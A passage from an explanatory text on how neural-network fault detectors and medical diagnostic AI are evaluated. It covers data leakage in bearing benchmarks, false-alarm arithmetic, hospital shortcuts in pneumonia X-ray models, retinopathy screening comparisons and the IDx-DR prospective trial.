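The 17 faults also leave out numbers 3, 9 and 15, which most researchers exclude because they consider them undetectable, according to *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026). That paper kept all 20 faults and reported a mean AUROC of 0.77. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty reading gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If the paper's detector got 0.5 on faults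 3, 9 and 15, leaving them out would raise its mean to about 0.82. Studies also split the data differently and use different measures, so a higher published score may not mean a better detector.

Classifiers do much better on the same simulated plant. Ammar Khodja and colleagues trained one that named the fault correctly 99% of the time. But its labels were the 20 simulated faults, so this figure measures how well it tells known faults apart, not how well it detects that something is wrong. The network also processes each sequence both forwards and backwards, so in a working plant it would have to wait for later readings before diagnosing an earlier moment.

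All of these figures are for a plant that keeps operating in the same way. A real plant may change its product, and in the simulation this changes the normal flow rates, pressures and temperatures. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses some runs in which the two products are made in equal amounts and others in which one makes up 90% of the output. An autoencoder trained only on the equal mix may flag normal operation at the 90% mix as a fault. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that a detector trained in one operating mode may not work in another, a problem called distribution shift.

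### The Case Western Reserve bearing data

The other standard test uses vibration recordings from a real machine, a two-horsepower electric motor that researchers at Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) ran with damaged bearings. A bearing has balls that roll between an inner ring and an outer ring. The researchers used electrical discharges to make a single pit, 7 to 40 thousandths of an inch across, in one of these parts. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Algorithms for Bearing Fault Diagnostics* (2019) describes the rig, which had a vibration sensor at each end of the motor and ran at loads from zero to three horsepower.

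Published scores on the CWRU data are close to perfect. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 on bearing diagnosis, nine of which used this data set. Those nine reported results between "above 94%" and 100%, seven of them above 98%.

*Advancing machine fault diagnosis* (2025) notes that the university did not create the data set to train and test learning algorithms, and that careless use can produce meaningless results. Each recording lasts about ten seconds. Each combination of fault type, size and position comes from a single damaged bearing, and all the recordings of a fully healthy machine come from one pair of bearings.

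### How data leakage inflates the scores

Data leakage is a flaw in a test that gives the network a clue it would not have in real use. Suppose a developer cuts each ten-second recording into one-second segments and randomly assigns eight to the training set and two to the test set. The segments don't overlap, but they come from the same bearing, in the same mounting, on the same day. A bearing's vibration has traits unrelated to its damage. Since each bearing in the CWRU data has only one kind of damage, a network that recognises the bearing can give the right answer without learning anything about the fault. Networks that make diagnoses from medical images can rely on similar shortcuts.

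Many developers try to make the test harder by training on some motor loads and testing on another. Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022), in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, pointed out that the same physical bearings then appear in both the training and test data, and proposed using separate bearings for each. Their comparison of several well-known networks indicated that the usual split lets a network learn features of particular bearings that may not carry over to others. Vieira and colleagues report that Hendriks's team and three other groups saw accuracy fall from nearly 100% to around 40–60% when they changed the split.

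A simulation by Vieira and colleagues shows how testing a model on bearings from its training set can inflate its score. They simulated 48 bearings, each with three measurements that depended weakly on whether it was faulty and a fourth that identified the bearing. No method using only the three fault measurements could be right more than 90.3% of the time. When the test included bearings from the training set, two simple models scored above this limit, which was possible only because they had learned to identify individual bearings. The model that scored higher on this test also did worse than the other on new bearings once training included at least four bearings.

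If a developer sets some bearings aside for testing, the network has fewer to learn from, and its score might fall for that reason alone. This could distort comparisons between different splits of real data. To avoid this, Vieira and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and changed only the test data. They used the CWRU data and data sets from Paderborn University and the University of Ottawa. The table gives the mean AUROC in per cent, and each range covers three ways of presenting the vibration signal to the network.

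| Data set | New bearings | Familiar bearings, new conditions | Later part of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 63–64 | 99.8–100 | 100 |
| Paderborn | 54–77 | 87–92 | 98.6–100 |
| Ottawa | 87–90 | 90–94 | 99.9–100 |

The CWRU networks went from nearly perfect to not much better than guessing, so leakage alone can account for scores like those in the 2025 papers. The 63–64% isn't necessarily the best a network can do, though, because each of these networks learned from only three recordings.

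Vieira and colleagues also trained networks more thoroughly and again tested them on new bearings. The best reached an AUROC of 93% on the Ottawa data, 80% on Paderborn and 75% on CWRU. A random forest that used measurements chosen by engineers did better on CWRU, with 85%. Large networks are good at memorising their training data, so Vieira and colleagues suspect that tests with data leakage have made deep learning look better than it is in this field.

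Even 85% is too low for an unattended alarm. With the threshold set to catch 90% of each fault type, the random forest also flagged 27–42% of the segments without that fault. The Ottawa network flagged only 7–9% of such segments for three of its fault types, but 46% for damage to the cage that separates the bearing's balls.

More training data would help only if it came from more bearings, because even a thousand recordings of one bearing contain little information about how bearings differ. When Vieira and colleagues kept the amount of training the same but spread it over more bearings, scores rose on the Ottawa data, and results on the other data sets suggested the same effect.

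However, the team that created the Paderborn data reported 98.3% accuracy with separate training and test bearings, and at least two later studies reported strong results with apparently strict splits. Vieira and colleagues tried to reproduce these results and could not. Another problem with the CWRU data is that any split of the recordings from the healthy pair puts the same bearings in both the training and test sets, as *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out. Vieira and colleagues worked around this by using the undamaged bearing at the other end of the motor.

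The warnings have had little effect so far. Vieira and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 40 of 41 CWRU studies were open to this kind of bias. Of the 18 papers from 2025 that they reviewed themselves, eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. These tests are unrealistic even for a plant that wants to monitor the same bearing at a different load, because a classifier can learn a bearing's fault only after that bearing has failed, and by then the plant should have replaced it.

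### Testing under changed conditions

Engineers also need to know which changes a network can tolerate. Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026), in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, changed one aspect of the CWRU or Paderborn data at a time. They scored the results by macro-F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, then averages the result over all labels. A perfect classifier scores 1. The last column shows what random guessing would score if all labels were equally common.

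| Difference between training and test data | Neural network's macro-F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Motor load (CWRU) | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Artificial damage, then damage from wear (Paderborn) | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Operating condition (Paderborn) | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Larger pits than in training (CWRU) | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Measurement setup (CWRU) | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| New bearings (Paderborn) | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The perfect score in the first row comes from a test in which the training and test data had no recordings in common but could share bearings. The network could therefore have recognised the bearings, as in the experiments above. The test with larger pits also used different bearings, so it cannot separate the effect of pit size from the effect of a new bearing.

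The poor result for the measurement setup has a more ordinary explanation, a mismatch in sampling rates. The training recordings contain 12,000 measurements a second and the test recordings 48,000, and Knap and colleagues did not convert them to the same rate. A vibration of the same frequency therefore spans four times as many measurements per cycle in the test data. An engineer who knew about the difference could correct for it, but a network installed with the wrong sensor setting would fail in much the same way.

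The result for new bearings is the most relevant to a maintenance crew, because worn bearings get replaced, but it is only slightly better than guessing. The test held back just four bearings, so another four might have given a noticeably different score, however many segments the researchers cut from each recording.

The row on damage from wear comes closest to conditions in a working plant. The damage came from accelerated lifetime tests, in which researchers run bearings hard until they deteriorate, rather than from deliberately made pits. The tests still took place on a laboratory rig, and Knap and colleagues list ageing sensors, changing background noise and slow drift among the conditions they have yet to test.

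Testing on working plants poses further difficulties. Ammar Khodja and colleagues, some of whom work at a French energy research institute with its own pilot plants, write that data from such plants typically lack labels for faulty and normal operation. Researchers there also change the settings deliberately, and a detector would have to distinguish these changes from faults. A simulated plant avoids both problems, which is much of its appeal but also a reason to be cautious about its results.

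### False alarms over a working day

Published detection rates are hard to judge until someone converts them into alarms per day. A detector that takes one reading a minute takes 1,440 a day. If each normal reading has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, a healthy machine will produce about 14 false alarms a day, and operators monitoring 50 such machines would get about 720. Designers do choose settings like this. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring*, for example, used a 1% level for its alarm limit.

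One remedy is to sound the alarm only after three readings in a row pass the threshold. If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The machine would then produce about one false alarm every two years.

The drawback is a later warning. A fault that pushes every reading over the threshold now triggers the alarm two minutes later, which many plants could accept. The delay is much longer for faults that are hard to detect. If each faulty reading has a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold, and readings are again independent, the average wait rises from 2 minutes to 14. At 10%, roughly the autoencoder's score on the hardest fault in the Tennessee Eastman table, the average wait rises from 10 minutes to more than 18 hours.

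False alarms in a real plant are unlikely to be independent. A hot afternoon or a drifting sensor affects many readings in a row, and a network whose input is the last hour of data receives almost the same input each minute. Suppose that 1% of normal readings still pass the threshold, but that after one does, the next has an 80% chance of passing too. The 14 false readings a day then come in about 2.9 runs, averaging five minutes each. A run has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of reaching three readings, so the operator still gets about 1.8 false alarms a day. The rule removes only about a third of the runs, whereas it would remove nearly all the false alarms if the readings were independent.

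Engineers can tell which case applies by running the detector on several weeks of normal data from the plant and counting the alarms. A false alarm rate calculated by treating each reading separately does not provide this information.

### What is known about industrial use

Engineers found early on that test data differed from plant data. In *The application of neural computation methods to forecasting and monitoring*, Cumming (1998) applied neural networks to data from British Airways engines to test whether they had a consistent advantage over linear methods in real applications. He suspected that many studies claiming such an advantage had used data that had already been cleaned. Operational data may have missing values, errors and wrong labels, and analysts usually have no control over their quality. Faulty sensors are a particular problem because a detector may mistake a broken sensor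 for a broken engine.

*Industrial application of neural networks* (Lennox et al., 2001) describes a broader, two-year investigation in which the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, the computer services company EDS and 24 international companies based in Britain applied neural networks to process monitoring and control. One project involved fault detection in vitrification, which turns material into glass. Lennox and colleagues concluded that neural networks can improve monitoring and control, but that the benefit has to be assessed for each problem and many applications may not justify them. The Tennessee Eastman and CWRU results, in which linear regressions and a random forest beat neural networks, suggest that this is still sound advice.

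More recently, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, collected 247 examples of AI use in 14 sectors, from its own staff and from an anonymous survey in late 2024 (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*). A quarter of the examples involved writing health and safety documents. Only 3.6%, about nine, involved predictive maintenance, the category that includes fault detection.

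That share is rough. A text-sorting program assigned the categories and was right in about 87% of a sample of 100, so a few misplaced examples could change a group of nine considerably. The survey was also voluntary and advertised mainly on LinkedIn by the HSE team, and Chambers and colleagues say the examples are not representative. A company with a long-established fault detector might not think of it as AI.

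The survey covered how companies made sure their systems were reliable, but the published results contain no detection rates or false alarm counts. Respondents named poor or missing data as their most common difficulty. They also worried that workers would trust AI too much and lose their own skills, and that frequent warnings would lead operators to ignore important ones.

Some companies said they required a person to approve safety-critical outputs, and some kept separate safety equipment that does not use AI. A pressure relief valve, for instance, opens at its set pressure whether or not a network has detected the fault. Such equipment limits the harm from a missed fault, but it does not make operators pay attention to alarms they have started to ignore.

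## Testing diagnostic networks on stored patient data

Hospitals store millions of scans along with doctors' diagnoses, whereas working industrial plants seldom have sensor records labelled with the underlying fault. Researchers can use the hospital records to test a diagnostic network on thousands of past patients without affecting anyone's care. But some of the stored diagnoses are wrong, and a network that does well on one hospital's scans may do worse on another's.

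### From a scan to a decision

Most networks that read medical images are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. The first layer of a CNN moves a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel underneath and adds up the results. Suppose each row of a three-by-three filter has the weights −1, 0 and 1. The sum is 0 over an evenly grey patch. If each row of pixels has the values 0.1 (dark), 0.1 and 0.9 (bright), the sum is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so this filter detects vertical edges.

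Later layers filter these results again and can pick out larger patterns. The last layer combines everything into one sum, which the logistic function converts into a score between 0 and 1. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used a CNN with almost seven million adjustable numbers to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. To save time, as is common, they started with weights from a network trained on ordinary photographs, then trained it further on X-rays.

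A threshold turns the score into a decision. One commercial system scores breast scans from 0 to 100, and its manufacturer recommends treating scores of 22 or more as positive, according to an abstract in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session*. To see what moving a threshold does, suppose a network gives three ill patients scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four healthy patients scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

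| Threshold | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.15 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of ill patients flagged (sensitivity) against the share of healthy patients flagged (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) was called AUROC in the previous section. Here it is the chance that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one. In the example, the ill patient scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

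The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner made every score ten times smaller, the AUC would still be 0.83, but a network with its threshold at 0.35 would miss all three ill patients. The AUC also covers thresholds that nobody would use. For a screening programme that can recall only 5% of healthy women, the relevant figure is the sensitivity at that point on the curve, and two networks with the same AUC can differ a lot there.

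AUCs from different studies are hard to compare because some studies use harder cases than others. *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography* (2026) cites one study in which a network had an AUC of 0.84 and another in which the AUC was about 0.93. The radiologists in the second study also did better than those in the first, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.81.

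### How a retrospective study works

A retrospective study uses existing records. Researchers choose a set of past patients and decide what counts as the correct answer, known as the reference diagnosis. They then run the network on the patients' scans and count how often it agrees with the reference. They often also score the doctors who first read the scans.

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest such studies, tested eight commercial systems on 1.2 million photographs from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. England screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The manufacturers had not used the photographs in development and could not see how people had graded them. The reference diagnosis was the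 final grade from up to three trained graders.

The choice of cases can make a network look better than it is. The abstract about the 0–100 system describes a test on 400 women, all with cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The system marked 88.8% of these cancers in the right place. The researchers also ran it on the same women's earlier scans, which radiologists had read as negative, and choosing only women with known cancers makes sense for that test. But the 88.8% can't be taken as the system's sensitivity in a screening programme, because the sample excluded cancers that radiologists had missed at screening. Specificity can't be calculated either, because the sample included no healthy women.

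The reference diagnosis may be only an opinion. Zech and colleagues took theirs from radiologists' written reports, mostly using software to find mentions of pneumonia. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, a report counted as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A doctor can't diagnose pneumonia from an X-ray alone, because the patient must also have symptoms that suggest it. A network that scores well against these labels is good at predicting what radiologists write, which is useful but not quite the same as detecting pneumonia.

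For many patients, nobody confirms the diagnosis. In the London programme, a more senior grader checks every case in which the first grader finds retinopathy, but only 10% of those in which the first grader finds none. Suppose 100 patients have retinopathy and the first grader detects 90 of them. A senior grader rechecks one of the ten missed patients, and the other nine stay in the records as healthy. If the senior grader makes no mistakes, the records show 91 ill patients, and the first grader's sensitivity appears to be 90/91, or 99%, rather than 90%. If a network correctly flags the other nine, they are counted as false alarms. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that this biases their comparison in favour of the human graders.

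Researchers can reduce the problem by following patients long enough for missed disease to appear. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 examinations from five English screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. According to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, the system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each scan. Both figures are low partly because the follow-up adds cancers found between screenings, some of which were probably not visible, or not yet present, on the day of the scan.

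The system's specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2% for the first reader. It would therefore have flagged about nine more healthy women in every thousand. It would also have detected roughly two more cancers per thousand women screened. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* says false positives were significantly reduced, which doesn't fit the system's lower overall specificity. The claim may refer to women at their first screening, for whom the system would have made 39.3% fewer recalls.

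Doctors and networks may have different information about the same cases. The London graders could look up a patient's eyesight test, but the eight systems received only photographs. When Rudnicka and colleagues also flagged everyone with poor eyesight, the lowest sensitivity among the eight rose from 84% to 87%. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (2026) describes QUADAS-C, a checklist for judging such comparisons. Reviewers use it to check, for example, whether the doctors and the model assessed the same patients, and whether each did so without access to the other's result.

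### The pneumonia network that could recognise the hospital

Zech and colleagues tested whether a network trained at one hospital would work at another. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai and hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on the NIH X-rays, one on the Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both. The table gives each network's AUC on X-rays it had not been trained on.

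| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did clearly worse at the other hospital. Both also scored lower in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so those differences could be due to chance.

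The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 when tested on both sets together, but only 0.733 on the NIH X-rays and 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai. The single-hospital networks scored almost the same on X-rays from their own hospitals, so the extra training data had not made the network noticeably better at telling apart patients within either hospital. Its combined score was higher because the combined test also compares patients from one hospital with patients from the other, and pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays, against 1.2% at NIH).

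This difference lets a network use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Roughly 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, would therefore give an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this and got 0.861.

They also trained a CNN to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, though. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the CNN could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions, on average.

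In another experiment, the researchers changed only how common pneumonia was in the data from Mount Sinai and NIH. When the rate was 5% at both, the network had an AUC of 0.739 on X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on X-rays from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is good evidence that networks use the hospital as a shortcut when that improves their predictions, but the fall is less certain because the confidence intervals for the two Indiana results overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, so its misleading internal score doesn't mean that pooling the data made it worse elsewhere.

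A network trained and tested at a single hospital can still learn to predict disease from where in the hospital an X-ray was taken. Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A CNN could tell the two departments' X-rays apart every time.

Even a test at another hospital would miss some shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network might learn to detect the tube instead. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, the network could do well in external validation and still miss untreated patients. Zech and colleagues raised this possibility. Finding such a shortcut requires testing the network separately on untreated patients or inspecting how it reaches its outputs.

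The same problem returned during the pandemic, when developers often took scans of COVID-19 patients from one source and healthy scans from another. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) warned that networks could learn the difference between the sources. It cited a model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different data set.

### External validations in 2025 and 2026

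Networks still tend to do worse on data from new places, but the size of the drop varies widely. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviewed six studies and found that performance was lower on external data in all of them. The table shows three of those studies, labelled by lead researcher, and a 2026 study of prostate tissue, *Finding Holes*. The prostate network is meant to detect cribriform cancer, which grows in a sieve-like pattern.

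| Study | Measure | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harper, tested on older trauma patients | Sensitivity | 85% | 86% |
| | Specificity | 94% | 70% |
| Giganti, prostate MRI | AUC | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Zhang, different hospitals | Accuracy | 92.3% | 91.1% |
| *Finding Holes*, prostate tissue | Sensitivity | 92% | 90% |
| | Specificity | 93% | 70% |
| | AUC | 0.97 | 0.90 |

In Harper's study and *Finding Holes*, sensitivity hardly changed, but the share of unaffected cases that the network wrongly flagged rose from 6% or 7% to 30%. Reporting only sensitivity would have hidden this increase. A hospital could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but given the prostate network's lower AUC, it would then miss more cases than the internal results suggest.

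Averages over many studies can also hide how much the results vary. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026) combined 29 studies of neural networks and other learned models that diagnose lupus. Average sensitivity was 92% in the 20 studies with only internal tests and 90% in the nine with external ones. But the 95% prediction interval for external sensitivity, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, ran from 32% to 99%. The two groups of studies also tested different models, so the averages don't show how much any one model's sensitivity fell in external tests.

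Changing the scanner alone may matter less than changing the hospital. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (2025) tested a network that predicts a lung tumour biomarker from images of tissue slides. When researchers scanned slides from one hospital system on three makes of scanner, the AUC stayed between 0.870 and 0.884. At two other institutions, it was 0.772 and 0.808. These institutions supplied only 95 and 76 slides, so the true differences between sites could be smaller or larger.

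This reassuring result for scanners may not apply to other kinds of image. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) reports the opposite for breast screening, and notes that most studies evaluate a mammography algorithm at one site on one device. When Kelly's team ran Google's system in the background at 12 sites, they monitored how many women it would recall and adjusted the threshold during the study, according to Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*. This is sensible, but it means a hospital can't install the system with a threshold chosen elsewhere and expect the published results.

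The London retinopathy study shows how much commercial products differ on the same patients. The table gives each system's results for disease serious enough for hospital referral, excluding images that the human graders could not grade.

| System | Sensitivity | Patients without referable disease who were flagged | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 16.9% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 26.1% |
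| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 60.1% | 18.5% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 22.1% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 39.4% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 47.0% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

Some of these differences come from the choice of threshold. NEC's system catches nearly every case but flags most patients, while MONA's flags few patients but misses more cases. Thresholds can't explain why DRISTi raised more than twice as many false alarms as Remidio at almost the same sensitivity. England's screening programme expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and only Remidio's figures meet both standards. That comparison puts the systems at a disadvantage, because they flag any retinopathy, including mild cases that need no referral, and the programme would use them only to decide which images a person should grade.

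All eight systems were more sensitive to proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced and dangerous stage, than to referable disease overall, with sensitivities from 95.8% to 99.5%. Retmarker's rose from 83.7% for all referable disease to 97.7%, but the three systems that already detected more than 95% of referable disease had little room to improve. Each system's results for proliferative retinopathy usually varied by less than two percentage points between patient groups. The gaps were wider for milder disease. DRISTi detected 91.0% of all referable disease in White patients but 83.9% in Black patients. It also falsely flagged 54.4% of White patients and 37.8% of Black patients. Since both rates were lower for Black patients, the system may have given their images lower scores overall, so that the same threshold worked differently for the two groups. Age could explain part of the gap in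 false alarms, since the false alarm rate rose from 25.4% at ages 30 to 44 to 66.4% at 75 and over.

The London study has no internal results, so it can't measure a drop in performance. It may also overstate how well products on the market perform overall, because only eight of the 25 manufacturers that Rudnicka and colleagues invited took part, and companies that expected poor results had an obvious reason to decline.

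### What a curated test set hides

Researchers often assemble a test set with a much higher proportion of ill patients than a clinic would see, because a random sample would contain too few to measure sensitivity well. As with the pilot reports of icing, this changes the share of alarms that are right even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In a sample of 1,000 people of whom 300 are ill, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly flags 270 people and wrongly flags 70, so 79% of its alarms are right. In the earlier example, where 1% of people were ill, the figure was 8%.

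Zech's results include an example of this. At each hospital, the researchers set the threshold of the network trained at Mount Sinai to detect at least 95% of pneumonia cases. At Mount Sinai, 48% of the network's alarms were correct, compared with only 1.4% at NIH. Lower specificity at NIH caused part of the drop, but the rarity of pneumonia there caused most of it. Even if the network had kept its Mount Sinai specificity at NIH, only about 2% of its alarms there would have been correct.

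Those thresholds also made the test easier than real use. To choose them, Zech and colleagues had to know which patients in each test set had pneumonia. A hospital installing the network would not know this about its future patients, so it might not get 95% sensitivity.

Curated sets also tend to leave out unreadable images. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026) describes a study of 875 patients with diabetes in which the system, which looks for retinopathy, could classify the images of only 63.4%. Examiners could not get an image from 10.5% of patients, and the system could not analyse the images of another 26.1%. If such a system detected 90% of cases among patients with readable images, and disease were equally common among the other patients, it would detect only 57% of all cases. A person would need to examine the patients the system could not classify.

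In London, the effect of unreadable images was greatest in older patients. MONA's sensitivity in people aged 75 and over was 76.2% when the researchers left out images that human graders had called ungradable. It fell to 59.1% when they counted those images as cases the system should have flagged. Cataracts, which can obscure the retina, are more common at that age, so a test set of clear photographs would leave out many patients who most need a careful examination.

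### What STARD-AI asks authors to disclose

Readers can spot many of these problems if a paper gives enough detail. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published STARD-AI, a reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies that use AI, in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). As *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026) summarises the guideline, researchers should explain where their data came from, how they labelled and processed it, and how they developed the algorithm. The guideline also covers external evaluation and fairness between patient groups.

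If papers stated where their data came from, readers could see when a COVID-19 study had taken its ill and healthy patients from different sources. If papers described the labelling, readers would know when "pneumonia" meant a mention in a radiologist's report. Separate results for each group would show gaps like those in the London study. Papers often omit such details. *TRIAGE* (2026) lists the origin of the data set among the frequent omissions in papers on diagnostic AI, along with the choice of threshold and the handling of missing data.

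*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) notes that the guideline's length may put authors off and that the guideline will work only if researchers, journals and regulators adopt it. A complete report can also describe a badly designed study, and authors can't disclose a shortcut their network has learned if they haven't noticed it. For example, Mount Sinai stored its emergency department's portable X-rays with the colours inverted, so that air appeared white. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they looked through the images, after their network had learned to separate the two departments perfectly.

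## Clinical trials of diagnostic networks

A prospective trial tests a diagnostic network as part of the whole process in a clinic. Someone has to take a usable image, the network analyzes it, and a doctor may then accept, misread or ignore the output. Tests on stored scans leave out the image-taking and the doctor's response. In a prospective trial, researchers fix the plan in advance and then follow patients as they arrive, including those who are hard to photograph.

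A trial can also resolve cases that stored data cannot, such as a mammogram that a network flags but two radiologists passed as normal. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, name these unconfirmed cases as a limitation of retrospective studies. In a prospective study, doctors can recall the woman and take a biopsy.

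### Randomisation and the non-inferiority margin

If a hospital finds more cancers in the year after it starts using a network, the increase may be due to something else, such as better scanners or a decision to invite older women for screening. A randomised trial assigns patients at random to be examined with or without the network. With thousands of patients, the two groups will be very similar in age, breast density and other characteristics, including those nobody measured, so a large difference in results is probably due to the network.

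A network that halves radiologists' reading may be worth having even if it finds no more cancers, as long as it doesn't miss many more. Researchers therefore often test for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin they chose beforehand. For a harmful outcome, such as a missed cancer, the condition is

upper end of the 95% confidence interval for (rate with AI ÷ rate without AI) < 1 + margin

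With a margin of 20%, the limit is 1.20. A trial that finds identical rates, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.15, passes. A smaller trial with the same finding but an interval from 0.71 to 1.40 fails because it has not ruled out a 40% increase. "Non-inferior" does not mean "equal", since even the trial that passed has not ruled out a 15% increase.

### IDx-DR, a diagnosis without a doctor

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy and gives a result that no doctor reviews. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 test of IDx-DR on people with diabetes at ten US primary care practices. Staff at the practices, who had never photographed an eye before, took the photographs after four hours of training.

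The company that made IDx-DR paid for the trial and helped to design it, so it had a motive and an opportunity to influence the result. To prevent this, an outside firm locked the software before the trial and denied the company access to the system and the results until the data were final. Graders at a specialist centre in Wisconsin made the reference diagnoses without knowing IDx-DR's results. They used photographs that certified photographers had taken with a better method.

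The researchers set two figures in advance for each measure, a minimum that the trial had to rule out statistically and a higher target.

| | Minimum | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The system's estimated sensitivity and specificity exceeded their targets, as Abràmoff and colleagues write, but the interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that IDx-DR detects more than 75% of cases and weaker evidence that it detects more than 85%. The whole interval for specificity lies above the target.

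IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild retinopathy, including all 16 with the most advanced stage. It also flagged 65 of the 621 who did not. The specificity in the table is slightly higher than these counts give because it is corrected for a change partway through the trial, when the researchers sought out patients with high blood sugar to get enough cases of disease.

The Wisconsin centre completed a diagnosis for 852 patients. IDx-DR could not read the images of 33 of them, so it gave a result for 96.1%. Ten of the 33 had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower the sensitivity to 83%, although a clinic that refers every patient with unreadable images to a specialist would still catch them. The centre did not complete a diagnosis for another 40 patients. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

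The 96.1% is much higher than the 63.4% in the later study of IDx-DR described in the previous section. In the trial, staff had three attempts to take a good image. If those failed, they used drops to widen the pupils, which 23.6% of patients needed, and had three more attempts. Staff in a busy clinic may not try as many times.

An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set. Some of the fall to 87% probably comes from poorer photographs and less carefully selected patients, but some of it comes from a stricter reference diagnosis. In the laboratory study, experts graded the same images that the system analysed, so the system could not be marked wrong for missing disease that those images did not show. The stricter diagnosis used the Wisconsin photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina and showed its depth.

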